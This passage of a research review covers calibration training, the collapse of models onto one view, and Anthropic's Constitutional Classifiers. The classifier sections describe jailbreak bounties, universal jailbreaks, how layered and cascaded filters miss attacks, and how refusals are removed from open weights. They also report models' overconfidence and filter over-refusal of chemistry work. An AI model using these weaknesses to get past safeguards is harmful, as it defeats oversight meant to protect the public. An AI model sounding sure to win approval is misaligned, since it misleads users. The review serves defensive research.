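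An earlier attempt with this reward had produced models that ignored the target. He and his colleagues traced the failure largely to GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose four of eight sampled answers are right and four are wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at a target of 90%, but after the division every right answer counts as +1 and every wrong one as −1 in both cases. The model therefore gets no signal that mistakes are penalized more heavily at the higher target. He and his colleagues removed the division and gradually reduced the largest penalties during training.

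With the change, raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90% led a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to decline about 49% of questions, up from about 19%. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the 90% target.

### From checkable answers to human preferences

The experiments with RLCR, decision tokens and confidence targets all used questions with checkable answers. Only Leng and colleagues changed the reward in RLHF itself. Their correction is cruder than the scoring-rule reward, but that reward can't simply replace it, because its formula needs a value for c, which records whether the answer is right or wrong. Advice on a difficult conversation or a summary of a long report has no such label, unlike a maths answer.

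A developer could have people or a reward model set c by approving or rejecting each answer. The mathematics would still work, but q would be the probability of approval. If the judge approves a persuasive but false claim 80% of the time, the reward is highest when the model states 80% confidence in it. If the judge also favours confident wording, the reward would train the model to seek approval by sounding sure.

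The other route is to train confidence on checkable questions and hope that the calibration carries over to questions that can't be checked. The results on unfamiliar tasks are somewhat encouraging, but those tasks were also checkable, and the error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. It is also unknown whether calibration learned this way would survive a later round of ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that scores a stated confidence of "10" above a "3".

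RLCR is the closest thing so far to a repair for calibration. The trained model states its confidence more accurately on tasks it hasn't seen, separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably, and doesn't need a second model when it answers. However, the user has to ask for a confidence rating, and the repair has been shown to work only on factual and mathematical questions.

### How well calibrated are current models?

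Tests of commercial models from 2026 show wide differences. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

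| | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | not given here |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% |
| Random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.188 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | not given here |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, and Flash-Lite scored the worst. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories, so post-training doesn't always make a model overconfident. Within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning effort was associated with a better (lower) score, 0.121 at the high setting compared with 0.141 at the low one.

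Accuracy also lowers the Brier score, so the near-tie between the volunteer and the best models does not mean they were equally good at recognizing doubtful answers. Someone who was right 70.5% of the time and gave 70.5% confidence for every answer would score 0.208. The volunteer, with the same accuracy, halved that score by knowing which answers were doubtful. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 0.143, and its actual score was little more than a quarter lower. This human baseline is weak, however, because it comes from one volunteer who had a minute per question.

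*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on questions for AI agents, with the evidence either easy to find or buried among other material. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Each model gave only a little more than 120 answers in each condition, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

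These scores don't show which training methods produced them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty as a core training objective that includes calibration, such as not guessing when confidence is low. A developer could pursue that goal with a scoring-rule reward, supervised examples or a rubric for human raters, so the description doesn't establish whether Anthropic used a scoring-rule reward. ByteDance builds its own models, but its work on confidence targets reports laboratory experiments on Qwen3, not the training of a released product.

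## Recovering the ability to express an opposing view after one-sided training

Calibration matters most for questions with a right answer. On questions without one, preference training can determine which side a model takes. A developer may want this as a default. For example, a cooking assistant can suggest meat, as long as it stops when the user mentions being vegan.

Dierking and colleagues tested separately whether a model settles on one view by default, which they call default collapse, and whether it gets worse at taking another view on request, which they call steerability loss.

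### Training towards one side of a value

The experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural-value dimension. One question about travel, for instance, offers a choice between a detailed schedule and deciding things along the way. The six dimensions cover attitudes to authority, individual autonomy, uncertainty, achievement, the long term and indulgence.

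For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve copies per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. All the training questions were multiple choice. The team held out every question about work or family, and a third of the others, for testing.

At each checkpoint, they ran three multiple-choice tests:

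- The default test asks the question without naming a view.
- The steering test describes one end of the dimension as a principle and orders the model to follow it, even against its own preference. A question counts as steerable only if the model obeys for both ends.
- The recognition test gives the same description but asks only which answer fits it. Again, the model has to be right for both ends.

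The team also removed the answer options and had the model reply in its own words. A language model judge rated these replies from 1 to 7.

### How the two losses grow

Supervised fine-tuning quickly shifted the models' default. By the end, Llama chose the trained side on nearly every held-out question, including those about work and family. Steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 training updates, and to 0.9% by the end. The models chose the trained side regardless of the view requested in the prompt.

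The loss was much smaller in free-form answers. Llama's score for arguing the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 means full obedience. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of this ability until late in training. A model can therefore fail almost every multiple-choice steering question and still argue the other side in prose.

DPO most clearly separated the collapse of the default from the loss of steerability. The default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% only with the weakest (β = 0.05). A developer could apparently have a firm default without giving up much steerability.

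With RLHF, the default depended on the penalty too. The final model chose the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. The closed-form solution predicts this pattern. With a reward gap of 0.3, which is typical of these reward models, the odds of choosing the trained side rise by a factor of about 4.5 at β = 0.2, which often isn't enough to overcome a model's original leaning. At β = 0.02, they rise by a factor of more than three million.

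When a random quarter of the raters' labels favoured the other side, the default at β = 0.001 was 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. The reward model had learned the majority's view and applied it to nearly every question, including those labelled the other way. With a 55/45 split, the default was still 70%.

In the multiple-choice tests, steerability under RLHF fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free-form answers, steerability fell with longer training, but a weaker penalty did not make the decline worse. The final free-form score was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 with the weaker penalty of β = 0.001.

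The way Dierking and colleagues computed the penalty may explain this. They applied it only to the relative probabilities of the two answer options, so it did little to stop the rest of the model's behaviour from drifting. At β = 0.1, the final models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, so the multiple-choice results also reflect only a small part of what the models would write. Ordinary RLHF penalises drift in whole responses, so it might protect free-form steerability better.

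### Unable or unwilling?

A model might fail the steering test because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but refuses to give that answer. The recognition test is meant to distinguish these two causes. Llama's recognition score fell from 76% to 11% during supervised fine-tuning, and it failed the recognition test on most of the questions where it failed the steering test. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the steering failures.

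That conclusion depends on what a failed recognition test means. A model that guessed independently for each description would pass about 25% of the questions, and a model that always chose the trained answer would pass none. A score of 11% shows that the description usually no longer changes the choice. The model may not understand the description, or it may habitually give the trained answer whenever it sees those two options. The recognition prompt looks much like the training questions, and the better results in prose suggest that habit is at least part of the problem.

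A second experiment also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steerability. It used Pew Research Center survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans held opposing majority views. Before training, Llama could follow instructions to give either group's view on 46% of the political questions, but it passed the recognition test on only 13%. It must therefore have followed the instructions on at least 33% of the questions without passing the recognition test. After one-sided training, steerability fell to 31%, while recognition rose to 33%.

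### Recovery from recognition questions alone

The team trained the twelve collapsed Llama models further, using only recognition questions, to see whether the lost ability could return. Each model saw descriptions of both ends of its dimension with the correct matching answers, but no instructions to adopt a view. The table gives averages on held-out questions.

| Llama 3.1 | At the start | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
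|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Steerability in prose (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability rose slightly above its original level, while the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. On the political survey questions, steerability rose from 31% to 66%, and the default was still at 90%. The gain also carried over to questions about work and family and to free-form answers.

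Some models failed in ways the averages don't show. One model, trained to favour short-term over long-term goals, kept its trained default on only 35% of questions. Seven of the twelve models put less than 20% of their probability on the two answer letters, but the other five were still 95% steerable on average, so the recovery is probably real. However, the judge accepted only 21% of one model's free-form answers as valid, which suggests that the extra training can damage ordinary writing.

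The experiment does not prove that better recognition caused the recovery. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may simply have learned to respond to a stated principle again.

### Was the other view hidden or erased?

Fast recovery suggests that one-sided training suppressed the ability to express an opposing view instead of erasing it. Researchers have used the same reasoning to study forgotten facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on facts about invented people, such as their birthdays, and then on questions about new ones. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining on half of the original people restored accuracy on the other half to at least 96%. The model could not have inferred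 the other half's birthdays from the retraining data, so it must have kept that information.

The test is less conclusive for values than for birthdays. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, but it might learn what "prefers predictability" means from the roughly 240 training questions in each dimension and apply that to new questions. Held-out questions therefore don't fully separate recovered knowledge from new learning. Training recognition on one dimension and testing steerability on another would be more informative.

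*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could hide an ability this way. It also uses facts about invented people. When all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, each training step shifts the model's internal representations of old and new facts in the same direction. The model then becomes more likely to answer any question from that part of the vocabulary, and recall of old facts with answers elsewhere collapses. In the paper's simplified model, the correct answer to most of the old facts still ranked above the others in its own half of the vocabulary. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in a small transformer. But separate changes to individual facts also built up slowly and caused lasting loss.

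One-sided value training has a similar structure, since every correct answer comes from the same side. A shared shift would explain why steerability disappeared so fast and returned so easily. But nobody has looked for one in the models trained on values, and even if it exists, longer training might still cause permanent damage.

Recognition training is partly a repair, because it changes the model, and partly a workaround, because it helps only when a prompt asks for the opposing view. It needs labelled examples of both views but no base model. It could restore the steerability that prompts for more varied answers depend on, but it leaves the model's default answers narrow.

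### Setting the mix of views during training

To change the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target mix of views, q, for questions on which people reasonably disagree. Training then maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base) − w · KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the mix of views in the model's answers and w is the weight on matching the target. The optimal share of each view s is

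p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = w/(w + β).

Here p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Answers that express the same view keep the relative probabilities they would have under ordinary RLHF, so a well-argued answer can still be more likely than a poor one. Soft Preference Learning, by contrast, weakens the effect of every reward difference, including those that reflect quality.

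In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 0.05, ordinary RLHF turned an even split into 98% for the favoured answer. If the two answers express different views and the target is an even mix, the favoured answer's share falls to 88% at w = 0.05 and 60% at w = 0.45. With an extremely weak KL penalty, that share would approach 100% under ordinary RLHF but reach only about 61% at w = 0.45.

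Measuring the mix of positions for each prompt separately would take too many samples, so the practical version pools answers across all relevant prompts. One language model judge identifies the relevant prompts, and another places each answer on the seven-point scale. An answer gets a bonus if its position has recently been rarer than the target and a penalty if it has been more common.

Pooling makes the target easier to reach, but a model can then meet it while always giving the same view on a particular question, as long as it gives the opposite view on others. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target the more natural goal for a deployed model. It would not help a user who repeats one question in order to hear different sides.

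Two preliminary runs tested the method on a Llama 3 8B model. Each rewarded one end of one dimension and set a target mix for another.

| Rewarded view | Its share, before and after | Dimension with a target | Distance from target (KL), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 43% to 97% | Authority | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% to 91% | Individual autonomy | 1.12 to 0.67 |

Both runs made the rewarded view more common and brought the other dimension closer to its target. The second run made less progress, partly because many questions about autonomy also involved indulgence, so the two goals conflicted. The paper compares the final models with the starting model, not with a run that used the reward alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the new term. Stance-distribution matching could become a way to repair default collapse, but nobody has shown that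 it preserves steerability.

### How much of this applies to released models?

Developers seldom train a model towards one end of a single value. Dierking and colleagues did so to isolate the effect, and they say the setup is not meant to describe deployed models. They also ran each configuration only once. Their results show that one-sided training can remove nearly all of a model's steerability, but they don't show that normal post-training does the same.

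Released models show a milder version of this problem. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models before and after their developers' instruction tuning. The models had to adapt to information in the prompt, for example by predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Accuracy was significantly lower after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in seven. On general capability tests, accuracy was higher in eight of 24 comparisons and lower in two, so the models had not become worse at using examples in general.

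Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on many answers from the same person or source at a time. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, its accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in three and lower in two. This suggests that post-training does not have to reduce steerability, but the method replaces ordinary instruction tuning and does not restore a model that has already been through it.

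Default collapse is easier to see in commercial models. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,280 personal problems from Reddit. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies took the same supportive, reassuring approach, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. Internal signals in the Olmo 3 model they studied were better than its replies at predicting whether to comfort, challenge or give practical help, so this model seems to have relevant information that it doesn't use.

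Training that model to imitate the human replies restored the variety, but much of the new criticism was cynical, and human raters preferred the original model's advice. A better method used the human replies only to choose the approach, let the model write the advice, and then applied reinforcement learning to improve its quality. Raters liked the resulting advice about as much as the original model's at first reading and expected it to help people more in the long term, but they also saw more potential for harm in it.

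## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering what an aligned model receives and produces

The fixes so far try to restore something the base model had, or to stop training from removing it. The base model never had refusals, so the aim here is instead to close most of the gaps that jailbreaks exploit while keeping the model helpful. A fair test must measure how often attackers succeed, what share of harmless requests the system refuses, and how much computation it adds.

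In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) left Claude unchanged and added two separate models, one to check what users send and one to check what Claude writes. They did this because, in early experiments at Anthropic, training the model to refuse attacks that had succeeded did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

### From written rules to two filters

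The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted ones include school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. For example, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper.

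The team turned these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful, without refusals, wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another language model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
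4. They added a pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data, which is much quicker than collecting examples by hand. The rules list permitted categories as well as forbidden ones. Including the permitted ones improved the filters' robustness by over 40%, probably because the filters learned to tell harmless chemistry from harmful, so the team could set stricter thresholds without blocking harmless requests.

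The filters are fine-tuned language models. They were more accurate when the team started from a base model rather than an aligned one, probably because an aligned model already classifies a broader range of content as harmful.

The input filter reads the user's prompt and gives one verdict. The output filter has to work while Claude is still writing, so after each token it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Its score at token t is the highest estimate so far,

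s(t) = max σ(z(τ)) over all τ ≤ t,

where z(τ) is the filter's raw output at token τ. The system stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, estimates of 2%, 5%, 70% and 10% would end the answer at the third token. Training uses the maximum for the same reason, since the system cannot resume an answer it has already cut off.

Some harmful text could still reach the user before the output filter stopped an answer. In a test with 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues found 117 answers that the filter stopped too late.

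### A prototype that resisted attack but refused too much

For the first large test, which was private, Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. Of these, 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got answers to all ten. An automatic grader counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give.

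Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, a cautious figure from an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Of the 113 reports, nine answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. They judged that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a software error that let users see up to 128 tokens after the output filter had triggered.

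The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The private test therefore shows that filters can resist determined attempts to bypass them, but the prototype refused too often to be used in an ordinary product.

To see how much each part contributed, the team reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system.

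| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | 16% |
| Model with refusal training | 14% |
| With an input filter added | 2% |
| With both filters | 0.5% |

Even the model without refusal training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. Refusal training made little difference to that 16%, while the filters stopped nearly all of it.

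### A version that a company could deploy

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. It used smaller models, more training data, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. They tested it with about 10,000 synthetic attacks, many of which combined several known jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters.

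In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures are for the deployable version, which had so far been tested only against automated attacks. The system that withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks was a prototype that refused far too many requests.

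Chemists would also run into the filters far more often than most users, which the average refusal rate does not show. In a set of harmless chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% of requests and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was that the filters were not good enough at chemistry.

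### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. The 339 who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

The system held for the first five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one that needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

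The demo made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas a company could patch a live system and investigate accounts that kept triggering alarms. On the other hand, the demo lasted only a week, and a real attacker who found a way past the filters would have no reason to report it.

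The private test and the demo are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty programme in which participants found one universal jailbreak. This apparently refers to the demo, since participants in the private test found none.

### Is a universal jailbreak the right thing to count?

All these tests looked for a single strategy that works for every question, which is a narrow target. Three of the four people who completed the demo obtained all eight answers without using a method that Anthropic counted as fully universal, a difference that would not matter to someone planning an attack. The threshold could also be set differently. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, and nine reports on the prototype contained answers to at least seven of the ten questions at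 the half-detail standard.

They reply that the greatest danger comes from non-experts, who need help with nearly every step of a long process and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such a person needs a method that reliably gets detailed answers to almost every question.

The paper illustrates this with a simple model in which an attacker must complete every step of a process. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. It assumes, based on the most successful participant's results, that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%.

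| Steps in the process | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 27% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

For 50 steps, these averages imply about a 36,000-fold reduction, and the median in the team's simulation was about 100,000-fold. A universal jailbreak would cancel the whole reduction because it would raise the chance of success at every step.

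Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and it favours the filters in one respect, because it assumes that an attacker can't notice a failed step and ask again. The first row shows that the filters hardly help against an expert who lacks a single piece of information. Counting universal jailbreaks is therefore a sensible measure for long projects by people with little training, the case Anthropic had in mind, but a poor one for harms that need only one good answer.

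### The second generation

The filters were weaker than the first tests had suggested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on Anthropic's own version of the first-generation design. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work.

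Attacks that got past the filters also reduced the model's ability. On GPQA's hardest questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. Under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the first generation of filters, it scored 32% and 49%. The gap between those two scores worried the team because it suggests attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

The old filters judged the prompt and the answer separately, which some attacks exploited. The team first replaced them with an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

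The second change was a cascade, in which a small filter checks everything and passes suspicious conversations, about 10% of the total, to a larger filter that makes the decision. Many false alarms from the small filter are acceptable because the larger one checks each flagged conversation. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

The third change made the first stage almost free. As Claude processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm:

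p = σ(w·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, and w and b are the learned parameters. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

The probe is hard to train because each conversation has only one label, although a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. If two answers share an opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm for the opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw score z over 16 tokens and weighted each token's loss in proportion to exp(z). Tokens with low scores then add little to the loss, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless. Confident false alarms still add a lot, which is appropriate because a single one can end an answer.

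The final system uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score is high enough, a larger filter also scores the conversation, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% filter). The table compares the four designs and gives each one's compute relative to the first.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions | Compute | Traffic refused |
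|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic reports that the whole final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which removes one of the main practical objections to filters.

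The drop in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests, because that figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. Against the team's own version of the first-generation design, the reduction is about a third, and the cascade without a probe had an even lower refusal rate. The measurements also come from different periods. The 0.05% was measured in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the filters scored conversations in the background.

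Evidence that the final system is more robust is weak. People attacked it for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. If it were only as strong as the first-generation design, the 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference from the cascade without a probe could easily be due to chance. These calculations also treat the attempts as independent, although many come from a person refining their own earlier attempt. The systems were also tested with different rewards and some different questions.

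The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak again depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but they require all eight when reporting the results. The one vulnerability in the final system yielded answers to at least six, which meets the majority definition. They also acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in the cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools.

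### When extra layers help

Developers often justify layering filters by saying that each catches some of what the others miss. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past two filters and 0.1% get past three.

But if 5% of attacks get past every filter of this type, and each filter misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, each filter on its own still misses 10%. Testing the filters separately could not distinguish this case from the first. Adding filters has a very different effect here, however, because at least 5% of attacks will get through no matter how many filters of this type are added.

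| Number of filters | Missed if misses are unrelated | Missed if 5% of attacks beat every filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more filters cannot bring the last column below 5%. Attackers can also choose which attack to use, so someone who finds a method in that 5% can reuse it and may succeed close to 100% of the time. This is why universal jailbreaks are a problem for layered defences.

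Repeated attempts are a threat even when the classifiers' misses are unrelated. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, as in the synthetic test of the first-generation classifiers, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate therefore protects much better if the company also notices and blocks accounts that keep trying.

Filters are less likely to miss the same attacks if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate filter's than two separate filters' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger filter's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two separate filters. This makes sense because the probe uses Claude's activations, while the separate filters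 use only the text.

However, these were recorded attacks by people who were trying to beat other defences. In an earlier study of filters that need little computation, Anthropic found that its best method slightly outperformed a separate filter while adding only one layer's worth of computation. Anthropic warned against relying on that result until attackers had adapted to the new method. For the final system, the 198,000 attempts provide that test, with the small numbers already described.

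In the first generation, either filter could block an answer, so an attack had to get past both. The chance of a miss was the product of the two filters' chances, while their false alarms added up. In a cascade, an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the cascade misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, which is worse than the second stage alone.

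A cascade reduces compute and false alarms. In the December trial, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. More than 99% of the conversations the probe sent on would therefore have continued normally.

### What outside testers found

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the jailbreaks were taking longer to find. For questions about biological misuse, breaking one leading system took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while breaking another system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method.

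AISI links this progress to several kinds of added protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, but does not name the two systems. The seven hours are therefore evidence about strong safeguards in general and cannot be compared with the 30 hours in Anthropic's own test.

Protection was much weaker in other areas. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This gap would be expected if a company trains its filters on a few categories and relies on the model's own refusals for the rest. Across models, AISI found almost no relationship between general capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it. More capable models could be easier to exploit if their filters don't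 keep up.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation weakens any argument that a system is secure because breaking it takes many hours of human effort, since computing time is much easier to buy than expertise.

Anthropic does not present the filters as sufficient either. In a report on its safeguards, it lists other measures, including rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, monitoring of public forums and black markets, and plans for a rapid response. In a later Risk Report, it also lists offline monitoring and access controls, and treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat.

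By 2026 Anthropic was applying the same approach to cyberattacks, where harmful and legitimate work are much harder to separate. When it redeployed Claude Fable 5, it published a list of the cyber harms that the model's filters should and should not prevent, along with a draft scale for jailbreak severity. Fable 5 passes many flagged cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

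According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 also combines a probe with a larger filter. Its rules let any user search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs, a search attackers are more likely to need. Vetted professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted. The first filters often blocked advanced chemistry, so chemists might benefit from a similar arrangement.

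### What the filters contain, and what they leave alone

Constitutional Classifiers work almost entirely by containment, so the dangerous knowledge stays in the guarded model. Anthropic gives some vetted users access to models without these output restrictions. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a lot can depend on keeping the filters in place.

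The company can keep the filters in place only while it runs the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without them, and AISI notes that basic techniques can also cheaply remove trained refusals from open models. For a hosted model, filtering has a practical advantage over repairing the model, because a developer can update a filter after an attack without retraining the model or risking its other abilities.

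Blocking bad answers does nothing for the variety of good ones. If a filter blocks a set of answers with total probability b, each remaining answer y has the probability

π(y|x) / (1 − b).

Filtering raises the probability of every permitted answer by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. A model that names California 95 times for every five times it names another state will continue to do so. Its stated confidence does not change either, because a wrong answer about history marked "95% sure" does not break any rule about weapons. Developers could build filters that reject repeated or overconfident answers, but the model would then have to generate replacements, which would tend to have the same faults.

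Filters can, however, support other fixes, but only against the categories of harm they are trained to catch. Wang and colleagues recommended them for collaboration between base and aligned models. Sharma and colleagues trained their deployable filters only on chemical weapons, so those filters would not stop a plan for a bank robbery.
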